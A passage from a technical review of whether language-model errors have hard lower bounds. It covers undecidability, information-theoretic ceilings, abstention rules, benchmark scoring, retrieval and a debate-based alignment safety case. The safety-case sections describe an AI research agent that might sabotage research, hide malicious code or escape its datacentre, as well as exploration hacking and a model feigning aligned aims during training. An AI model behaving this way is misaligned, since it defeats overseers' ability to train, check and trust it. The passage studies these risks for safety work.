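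They also prove that, for an undecidable policy, every filter that makes random choices misjudges some output at least half the time. This is a numerical lower bound on error, but it applies to one output that users might never trigger.

A low average error offers little protection against someone who searches for the failures. Suppose a share α of uses are attacks, each attack gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of damage. The expected damage per use is then at least ασλ. If 1 use in 10,000 is an attack, 1 attack in 10 succeeds and each success does £1 million of damage, the expected damage is at least £10 per use. This is a lower bound on harm, which is closer to what a safety case needs than a count of wrong verdicts. But α, σ and λ have to be estimated from evidence about attackers. The bound also holds for decidable policies, so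 it doesn't depend on undecidability.

Amer and colleagues argue that inspecting outputs cannot guarantee that a system will never output X if X is defined by its meaning or effects. They advise writing the requirement as a tolerated error rate, under a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary. If a deployment needs an exact guarantee, they suggest controlling actions instead of text. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can block every attempt to delete a file, because it does not have to predict what a program will do. This works only if the monitor can detect and block every action and has a list of the harmful ones.

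### Valid output and full coverage

The diagonal argument constructs a truth specifically to make a given model wrong. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) also assumes an opponent, but its main result is positive. In its setting, a language is a set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the algorithm knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a valid string that it has not yet seen, and it is never told whether it was right.

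E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, in general, no algorithm can work out from such examples which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is easier. For every countable list of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

However, the algorithm may end up using only a small part of the language. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones. The list contains the language of all whole numbers and, for every number a, the language of all whole numbers from a upwards. An algorithm that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will never make an error. But to cover the whole language, it also has to decide whether numbers below its smallest example are valid, and no finite set of examples is enough to determine this. If the smallest example so far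 is −5, an algorithm that includes lower numbers will be wrong if the language starts at −5, while one that always stops at its smallest example will miss infinitely many valid numbers if the language has no lowest number.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that this conflict is general. If the languages on a list cannot be identified from examples alone, no generator in a very broad class can learn to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. The class includes every system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

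The proof is by contradiction. For these generators, a program can check whether any given string is a possible output. If the possible outputs eventually matched the unseen valid strings exactly, the program could be used to check whether any string was valid. An algorithm could then test each language on the list against more and more strings, discard the wrong languages, and eventually identify the right one, which contradicts the assumption that the languages cannot be identified. If the training data also include invalid strings labelled as invalid, however, both goals can be achieved together for every countable list.

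The error that Kalavasis and colleagues study is the probability, over random training sets, that the model's possible outputs include anything invalid or copied from the training data. A model that writes one invalid string in a trillion outputs fails this test as fully as a model that is always wrong, so this error is not an error rate in the sense a safety case needs.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an error rate, the share of steps at which the algorithm is wrong in the long run. For every rate above zero, the paper constructs a collection of languages on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. These collections are all uncountable. Any collection of languages that computer programs can define is countable, because there are only countably many programs, and on such a collection an algorithm can achieve a long-run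 rate of zero. The rate also measures errors in a game against the worst possible opponent, not the share of users' questions that get a wrong answer.

A low error rate can mean little if a model has narrow coverage, just as it can if the model often abstains. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that validity and coverage are each trivial to achieve alone, since a generator that repeats its training examples never hallucinates, and one that can output anything covers everything. Narrow coverage may be acceptable for the pension fund, because its chatbot needs only one clear way to state each payment date, not every true sentence about pensions. The conflict between validity and coverage therefore does not stop the chatbot from getting fewer than 1 date in 100 wrong.

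### The reliability ceiling

Even a model with unlimited computing power cannot reliably answer a question that leaves out something the answer depends on. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how much is missing with tools from information theory. Let X be the input and Y the correct output. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y before seeing the input. For 365 equally likely dates, it is log₂ 365, or about 8.51 bits. H(Y|X) is the average number of bits still needed after seeing the input. The difference between them, I(X;Y), is the information that the input gives about the output. The reliability ceiling is

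R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input removes.

A model computes its output from its input X, possibly with random choices unrelated to the correct answer Y. Its output therefore cannot carry more information about Y than X does. This result, the data processing inequality, holds for models of every size and design. In this sense, no model can exceed R*.

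Whether information counts as missing depends on what the calculation treats as random. In the proof for arbitrary facts, a stranger's birthday counts as random only because the model has no information about it. If the model learned the birthday in training, the question is enough to determine the answer.

Majumdar divides the gap below a perfect score into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u.

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from information that exists and that somebody could give the model, such as a record in a database. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from things that have no settled value, such as a reader's taste in poetry. Extra context can raise the ceiling by at most δ_r. Formal proofs and arithmetic have neither gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, which better records or more tests can close. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective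 gap that no context removes. (Majumdar's scaling law likewise treats H(Y|X) as a loss that larger models and more data cannot reduce.)

Majumdar supports the claim that ceilings differ between tasks by looking at tests on which the best models now get similar scores. The top scores are close to perfect on the mathematics tests in this group but well below the maximum on most of the writing tests. This fits the theory but does not measure R*, since flawed grading or similar training data can also make scores level off.

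Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) reach a related result in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* by treating the prompt as a channel with limited capacity. In their example, a patient's pain can take any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Each report covers an interval of width 0.1, so even the best possible estimate has a typical error of about 0.03. A better model or data from more patients would not reduce this error, but a richer description of the symptoms might.

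Mguni and colleagues also show that a safety rule can create an error floor. If a rule caps a model's estimate of the chance that a patient needs urgent care at 50%, the model cannot be accurate about a patient whose true chance is 90%. They measure both floors by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, so neither floor is directly a share of wrong answers.

### From missing information to an error rate

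R* is not an error rate either. Suppose a question about a stranger's birthday reveals the month. About 4.93 of the 8.51 bits needed to identify the date are still missing, so R* is 0.42, but the best guess is right only 12 times in 365, or about 3% of the time. Conversely, if a machine is faulty on 1% of days and the input contains no clue about which days, R* is zero, but a model that always answers "no fault" is right 99% of the time.

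Fano's inequality turns missing information into a lower bound on error. Suppose there are M possible answers and a model is wrong with probability P. Somebody who has seen the model's answer now wants to learn the correct one. It takes at most one bit to tell them whether the model was right. If it was wrong, which happens with probability P, it takes at most log₂ M more bits to tell them the correct answer. On average, then, 1 + P log₂ M bits are enough. But the model's answer contains no more information than the input did, so at least H(Y|X) bits are needed. It follows that

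P ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂ M.

For the birthday of a stranger about whom the model knows nothing, this gives P ≥ (8.51 − 1) / 8.51, or about 0.88. The true minimum is 364/365, or about 0.997. The bound is lower because it allows a whole bit for whether the model was right, when that is almost certain to be "no" and takes only about 0.03 bits on average. The full form of the inequality avoids this waste:

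h(P) + P log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Y|X),

where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. For the unknown birthday, it gives exactly 364/365.

The full form can also give a useful bound for yes-or-no questions, where the simple form never gives one above zero. If half a bit of information about the answer is missing on average, any model is wrong at least 11% of the time. The theorem about arbitrary facts gives no lower bound for such questions.

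Majumdar proves a version of Fano's inequality for whole texts that can count close enough answers as correct. For a single date, it also gives a bound of 0.88. The bound is much weaker for long outputs, because the formula divides by the largest number of bits the text could carry. If the same unknown date is the only uncertain part of a 200-token reply from a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, the bound falls to about 0.002. A reviewer should therefore apply the inequality to the date, not to the whole reply.

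The reviewer should also check what counts as an error. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how often a model fails to give the correct answer, and abstaining counts as a failure. To get a lower bound on false statements, the safety case would have to cover a model that always answers, or subtract from that bound the share of questions on which the model abstains.

### What deployers should do, and what they can calculate

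Xu and colleagues make the strongest demand, that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. The diagonal argument gives little support for this advice, though it may be good. A model combined with a rule-based filter is still a program, so there is some other ground truth that the combination gets wrong. Aids help when they supply information about the question at hand, as Xu and colleagues say databases do, but then the reason to use them is that the model lacks that information, not the diagonal argument.

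Majumdar's advice to companies follows from the two gaps. Companies can automate tasks in which the input determines the answer, and supply the missing context where the gap is resolvable. A person should judge any part of a task that is subjective. Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safeguard to state exactly what it guarantees, what harm it might do by blocking useful output, and who has the authority to question and repair it. They add that having a person approve each step is not responsible oversight unless that person has enough information, time and authority to refuse.

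Of the three arguments, only the one from missing information gives the pension fund a useful number. Majumdar acknowledges that R* cannot be observed directly and that estimating it from limited data is an open problem. This is a serious obstacle for essays or advice, but estimation is easier when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose that 2% of members' questions ask for the next payment date without naming the scheme, that these members are spread evenly over four schemes with different dates, and that the chatbot cannot see their records. Each of these questions is missing two bits of information, and the full form of Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 3/4 on them if the chatbot always answers. The error rate over all questions is therefore at least 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 in 100, which rules out the fund's claim of fewer than 1 error in 100.

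The fund could work this out from its own question logs and membership records, without seeing the model's training data. It could also fix the problem by having the chatbot ask which scheme the member belongs to, or look it up. Either would supply the two missing bits and remove this lower bound on error.

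## The view that data and post-training can remove these errors

The other floors, like the one for the pension fund's ambiguous questions, depend on conditions that developers can often change, so some researchers think a well-built product need not have any floor. Kalai and colleagues take this view even though they proved the floor for arbitrary facts. They think a deployed model should respond "I don't know" where a model fresh from pretraining would guess. Suzuki and colleagues argue that enough good data can make the error rate as small as anyone wants. Developers can also let the model look up facts that its training left out.

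### How abstention removes the floor

To rebut the claim that every language model must hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that anyone could build from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and does arithmetic, such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. The theorem allows this because the system's output is so unlike real text that the miscalibration term, δ, cancels the lower bound on error.

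If a model abstains on only some of the questions it can't answer, the floor falls but doesn't disappear. Suppose the model has no information about 20% of the birthdays people ask for, and real text always states a date. If it abstains on half of the unknown birthdays, δ rises to 0.1, and both the floor and the actual error rate fall from about 0.2 to about 0.1.

A model can be poorly calibrated as measured by δ and still have the accurate confidence it needs to decide when to abstain, because δ measures whether the model produces certain statements as often as they occur in real text. For example, a model can correctly give its best guess at a stranger's birthday a 1 in 365 chance of being right and, for that reason, not state it. This raises δ, because people who write about birthdays do state them.

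When OpenAI announced this research in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues called "Hallucinations are inevitable" a misconception: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." They added that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can determine the answers to some questions. In *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues attributed hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". But in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, from November 2026, their co-author Vempala says that "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". These statements are compatible if Vempala means models that stay calibrated to their training text and OpenAI means models that have learned to abstain. A developer who relies on either statement in a safety case has to show which kind of model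 it is deploying.

### Chow's rule

The question of when a machine should decline to answer is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for pattern recognition systems, such as those that read printed characters. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining.

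Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, 3 gives 3/4, and 9 gives 9/10. With a penalty of 999, one wrong answer cancels out 999 right ones, and the model should answer only if it has more than a 99.9% chance of being right.

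To apply the rule to the pension chatbot, suppose that for 90% of members' questions, its best answer has a 99.95% chance of being right. The chance is 95% for another 4% of questions, 80% for 3%, 60% for 2% and 10% for the last 1%.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Questions left unanswered | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 1.7% |
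| 3 | 0.75 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.26% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 10% | 0.05% |

The fund claims that fewer than 1 in 100 answers give a wrong date. This is false at a penalty of 1 and true at a penalty of 3, but at the higher penalty another 2% of the questions go unanswered.

If the model's confidence is accurate, a threshold of t guarantees that, on average, at most a share 1 − t of its answers are wrong, which is the kind of upper bound a safety case needs. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstention rates at different thresholds, without grading any answers, though this too requires accurate confidence. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 leaves another 3% of questions unanswered. Each withheld answer had a 10% to 25% chance of being wrong, so the change must have prevented errors on 0.3% to 0.75% of all questions.

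### Why models guess anyway

Post-training could teach a model to follow Chow's rule. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because developers select and tune models by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), most of which count only correct answers. The penalty for a wrong answer is then zero, so the threshold is also zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining when a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. This is because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses would on average score 10 points more than an otherwise identical model that abstains, and make 3,640 false statements.

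The same incentive can operate during training. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for abstaining pushes a model to answer every kind of question it is trained on, including kinds it has no good basis for answering.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that were influential in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, tests whether models can fix software and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty fix. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade each response out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations, so guessing may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination tests will help much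 while the main rankings reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

They propose open rubrics, in which each question states how it will be scored. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points, a right one earn 1 and "I don't know" earn 0. Or a question could offer 75% credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. These schemes create the same incentive on different scales, since subtracting 0.75 from scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have also penalized wrong answers. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that readily abstains loses points on lenient tests and one that readily guesses loses points on strict tests, so no single model is best on both unless it is always right.

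To test whether open rubrics would change developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would reject it. With open rubrics, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence than the others, because in that case the remedy was to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

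As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people who use a chatbot rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The pension fund could state one in its chatbot's standing instructions, because it has some idea how serious a wrong date would be. A general-purpose chatbot would have to infer the stakes from the question, and be more careful about the weight limit of a lift than about the meaning of an acronym.

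### What abstention costs

A model that abstains still has no answer to the questions in the missing mass, but it leaves them unanswered instead of getting them wrong. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves a version of this for any threshold t of at least 1/2. In the worst case, the smallest possible shortfall in a learner's score equals the missing mass, and a learner that never answers wrongly achieves it. For learners that never abstain, the smallest possible shortfall is 1/(2(1 − t)) times as large, which is 5 times at a threshold of 0.9 and 500 times at 0.999.

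Many users may not accept so many unanswered questions. OpenAI's example of progress was a model that made far fewer errors than an older one but abstained on 52% of the test questions. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Hacker News commenter who objected, "Nobody would use something that did that". The 52% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, since the test questions are obscure, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The pension chatbot in the earlier example met its limit with 3% of questions unanswered.

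Abstentions can also be more helpful than a bare "I don't know". *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test on which several models declined to answer about half the questions, recommends "constructive abstention", which means telling users how to find reliable information. The pension chatbot, for example, could give the phone number of the office that holds the old scheme's records.

The complaint about usefulness gives reason to doubt that companies will sell cautious models, but it does not show that they cannot build them. If commercial pressure later led the developer to lower the threshold, the error rate would rise and the developer would need new evidence for its safety case.

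A score that penalizes wrong answers can identify a useless model that always abstains, which the error rate alone cannot do. Such a model scores zero, while a model with accurate confidence scores above zero if its confidence in any answer exceeds the threshold.

A more serious objection is that a model can abstain at the right times only if it can tell which of its answers are unreliable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this can be easier than being accurate, and that it takes much less computation. Their example is a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline every question in Māori. They concede that a model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it must judge its confidence in each answer. A capable model probably faces this harder task on most questions.

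Comparing two answers helps when wrong answers vary. Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 times, but a model that gives the same wrong date every time would pass the check. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, all four models were so overconfident without the remedy that, at penalties of 3 and 9, they would have scored higher by never answering. If the pension chatbot's most confident answers were right 98% of the time instead of 99.95%, then even at a penalty of 999, 2% of its answers would be wrong. This is 40 times the rate in the table, so the fund's claim would be false.

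*I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes methods that train a model to abstain from those that add a refusal procedure to a finished model. Its own method needs no retraining. Whichever method a developer uses, auditors can check that the model abstains when it should by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues suggest.

There may also be a theoretical limit on how well a system can abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a proof by Bastounis that even an idealised system that reasons consistently must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs where it should have declined to answer. Like the diagonal argument, this result gives no error rate for the questions people ask.

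### What enough good data can do

Suzuki and colleagues do not rely on abstention. They assume that every question s has at least one acceptable answer and that users' questions come from a fixed distribution μ. The training data consist of m question-and-answer pairs. The questions are independent draws from μ, and every answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a training algorithm that works for every such distribution and every possible truth. For any ε and η above zero, there is a number m₀ such that, if m is at least m₀,

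P(error rate of the trained model < ε) ≥ 1 − η.

The number m₀ depends on μ, ε and η, but not on which answers are acceptable or how complicated the truth is.

The algorithm in the proof stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough draws, the table covers a finite set of questions that carries nearly all of the probability in μ. The model still fails on infinitely many others, as Xu and colleagues' theorem requires.

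A blank counts as an error here unless it is an acceptable answer, so the memorising model's error rate is at most the missing mass. The theorem therefore relies on the missing mass shrinking as the training set grows, which also reduces the lower bound on error for arbitrary facts. If blanks counted as abstentions, the memorising model would never err, regardless of the amount of training data.

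How much data this takes depends on how varied the questions are. If the pension fund's members ask 10,000 different questions equally often, 46,000 training examples reduce the expected missing mass to 1 in 100, and 92,000 reduce it to 1 in 10,000. A fund could plausibly collect that many examples.

Without any assumption about which questions people ask, the numbers become absurd. Suzuki and colleagues calculate a sufficient number of examples from a length n that few questions exceed. If A is the number of characters in the alphabet and c is the share of questions with at most n characters, the number is

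m₀ = A^(n+1)/(1 − c) · ln(A^(n+1)/(2(1 − c))).

If questions use 27 characters (the letters and a space) and 99% of them have at most 20 characters, this gives about 10³⁴ examples for an error rate of roughly 2%. A better algorithm would not avoid the problem, because Suzuki and colleagues also prove that with fewer than a certain number of examples, any algorithm has an average error rate of at least 1/2 for some truth and some mix of questions. That number also grows exponentially with question length. If the developer has no information about how long questions are, no number of examples chosen in advance is enough for every mix.

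Suzuki and colleagues reply that real models do not need this much data, because natural language has patterns. Their theorem deliberately ignores these patterns so that it assumes no more than the diagonal argument it answers. The reply is fair for payment dates that follow a rule, but facts that follow no rule have no patterns for a model to learn. If the only document about a closed scheme is lost, no algorithm can recover its payment dates from the remaining data.

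Two of the theorem's assumptions are also hard to meet. The first is that every training answer is acceptable, though Suzuki and colleagues note that the argument essentially still works if the most common answer to each question is acceptable. The second is that the truth stays fixed. Payment dates change every year, so a model that memorised last year's dates would give wrong answers even if its training data had no gaps.

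Suzuki and colleagues argue only that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. They cite data compression as a case where a tiny error probability is good enough, since engineers accept codes that very rarely lose information. They add that whether such errors are acceptable elsewhere depends on the application.

### Looking the answer up

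A developer can supply facts when someone asks a question instead of training the model on every fact. In retrieval, the system searches a database or the web for text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input. The model then bases its answer on that text. The pension chatbot would look up the member's scheme in the payments database and state the date given there.

Retrieval avoids the lower bound on error for arbitrary facts because the model only has to copy a date from a record, a general skill it can learn from other records. Retrieval also handles dates that change, because staff can update a database without retraining the model.

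Tools such as calculators help in a different way, by replacing a calculation that the model does unreliably with one that a program does correctly.

Kalai and colleagues agree that retrieval reduces hallucination, but they warn that it does not eliminate it. Under accuracy-only scoring, a model still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Search may also not help with mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

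With retrieval, the error rate depends on how often each step fails. Suppose the database search returns the right record for 99.5% of members' questions, and the chatbot misstates the date from a correct record once in 1,000 times. When the search fails, the chatbot abstains 80% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong date. Its error rate is 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.2, or about 2 in 1,000. If it gave a wrong date every time the search failed, the rate would be about 6 in 1,000. Both rates are within the fund's limit of 1 in 100, but the fund could rely on them only after measuring each kind of failure on its own members' questions.

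## The view that a known error rate can be tolerated

The pension chatbot gives about 2 wrong dates in 1,000 even when it can consult a payments database. Some researchers would accept such errors in the safety case instead of trying to remove them all. The developer would establish an upper bound on the error rate, then design the deployment so that errors at that rate cannot do serious damage.

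The most detailed example comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system somewhat more capable than its staff will not sabotage the company's research. Buhl and colleagues call it a sketch because it depends on techniques that nobody has developed yet.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

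The system in the sketch is a language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy, the agent, runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, and the agent has about 12 hours to run whatever experiments it needs. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. Another copy advises staff but cannot run code, and it would need its own safety case. The agent might produce false results, hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre. The sketch covers only the first of these dangers in detail.

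Agents already do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that devise training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one.

The safety case makes four claims:

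1. Training has taught the system to play a debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

So ε is the tolerated error rate, and how small it should be depends on how much harm is acceptable.

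### Training by debate

People cannot reliably grade the work of a system that knows more than they do, so the company sets two copies of the system to debate each answer. One copy, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and keeps breaking it down in the same way until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human judge, or a model imitating one, to check. The prover scores points by showing that the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

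The estimator gives probabilities because earlier forms of debate had a weakness. Suppose the prover falsely claims that a large number is prime. It splits the possible factors into q ranges and says that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that a factor exists, but finding it could take far more computing power than either copy has. Under the old rules, the opponent had to say which range had the factor, so it would usually lose. The estimator can instead give each range a 1/q chance of containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 1/q, so the prover gains little.

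Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proved a guarantee for yes-or-no questions under two conditions. The system must be able to answer the question and every subclaim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most p of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most s·p of being wrong, for some modest number s. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. The claim that most studies found this has s = 4. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions and both copies play close to optimally, then

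error rate < 5 · s^(d+1) · γ,

where d is the number of times the prover splits a claim.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, which has the same effect as abstaining. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later corrected it. A company that had relied on the earlier version would have had a gap in its evidence for claim 2.

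### The low-stakes condition

Claims 3 and 4 rely on an idea from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions has little effect, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. If the system starts to fail on a new kind of question, the company can collect examples and retrain it before the failures together do much harm.

Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the whole deployment, including its later effects. Let k be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. Regret is the value that an aligned system of equal ability would have achieved (one that pursues what its developers intend), minus the value actually achieved. Christiano's goal is

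regret = O(ρk√T),

which means that, for large T, regret is at most some constant times ρk√T. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up.

Regret is the sum, over all T decisions, of the gap between what the aligned system would have chosen and what the real one chose. Each gap is at most ρ, so without learning the sum could reach ρT. Learning shrinks the gaps, so the sum grows only with √T. Mathematicians have proved this for standard training methods when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss function is not convex, so Christiano can offer only informal reasons to expect a similar result.

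The bound also assumes that the training signal is always right. In the debate sketch, the signal is wrong in up to a fraction ε′ of cases, so Buhl and colleagues give the bound as O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term counts the maximum loss, ρ, for each of the ε′T errors.

Suppose one decision can lose at most £10, retraining lags by 100 decisions and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring the constant, the two terms give these average losses per decision:

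| Decisions (T) | Loss while the system learns (ρk/√T) | Loss from remaining errors (ρε′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £1.00 | £0.10 |
| 100 million | £0.10 | £0.10 |
| 10 billion | £0.01 | £0.10 |

As the number of decisions grows, the cost of learning becomes negligible, but the bound on the loss from remaining errors stays at 10p per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, that allows a loss of £1 billion, so a company should check the total loss as well as the average.

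A deployment can be unsafe overall even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano warns that if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, thousands of small changes could leave people worse off, even though none of the changes looks alarming.

### Counting bad actions

To defend claim 4, the company would estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage a research project. It would then show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. The company would assume that every error is as harmful as possible, because nobody can tell which errors the training signal misses.

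Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, ε is 1 in 1,000 and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. The agent then averages 10 bad actions per run. If errors are independent, the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. But an agent that takes 100 bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the others has the same average, and it could sabotage a tenth of the company's projects. So the company needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

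The sketch has several defences against clustering. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for one run to set up failures in the next. The company also trains a separate version of the model to check the finished paper in repeated debates, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. But these debates are not independent, because any flaw that reliably fools the judge would pass every time.

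### Where an error floor enters

In Christiano's measure, an error adds nothing to regret if an aligned system of equal ability would also make it. The sketch is stricter because it defines honesty as giving correct answers. A wrong guess therefore counts towards ε even if no system could have known the right answer.

Suppose that in 1% of its actions the agent has to choose between two versions of a dataset, and nothing in the datacentre indicates which one the company uses. Any agent that always chooses will be wrong in half of these cases on average, which gives an overall error floor of 5 in 1,000. Since this is above the ε of 1 in 1,000, no amount of debate training could make claim 3 true.

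The company could narrow the questions to exclude projects that depend on undocumented choices. It could let the agent abstain and ask staff which version to use, though it would then have to change the sketch's definition of honesty so that abstentions don't count as errors. Or it could make the setting more tolerant of errors by shortening runs from 10,000 actions to 2,000, so that an error rate of 5 in 1,000 again gives 10 bad actions per run. If sabotage still takes 100 bad actions, the company could raise ε to 5 in 1,000, but the agent would do less research in each run.

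A floor well below ε can still weaken the evidence for claim 2. If every model gets at least a share f of the questions wrong, the debate theorem's condition that the system can answer them fails on at least that share. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below 5 · s^(d+1) · f. With s = 4 and two rounds of splitting, this is 320 times the floor, so with a floor of 1 in 1,000 the theorem could at best guarantee an error rate below 32%. The actual rate might be far lower, but the company would need other evidence to show it.

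### What the sketch still lacks

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One major gap concerns claim 1. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Its scores would then level off as if it had learned to play well, even though it had not tried better strategies. One proposed test is to keep training the estimator while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's score hardly falls, the prover was probably not holding back. Nobody yet knows how to reliably guarantee that a model is not exploration hacking.

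Claim 2 depends on the human judges. Their random mistakes average out over many debates, but if they consistently favour the wrong answer to some kind of question, training will teach the system to give that answer. These systematic errors set a lower limit on ε′, however much the model knows. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore requires a debate procedure to stay safe under both random and systematic errors.

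Experiments give limited support. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this success has not carried over to settings where debaters and judges know about the same amount. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods of overseeing AI succeed, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so those results are weak evidence about a system that knows more than its judges.

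Three of the sketch's four authors later described a further problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a company uses AI agents to judge whether its next model is safe, and the agents write ten papers that each conclude it is. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes because they share their training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. If they are right, a low error rate on individual answers would not be enough to make the overall safety judgement reliable.

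### When one error is too many

In a high-stakes setting, a single error can do unacceptable damage, so Claim 4 is false by definition. Claim 3 also loses its support, because retraining after the first serious error would be too late. The company would have to show in advance that the system will behave as well in deployment as it did in training, even if the system had only pretended to share the company's aims during training.

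A low average error rate may not be tolerable when losses are irreversible. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions is about 63%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. They study a learner that can ask a mentor for help and aims to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. They prove that, in general, such a learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

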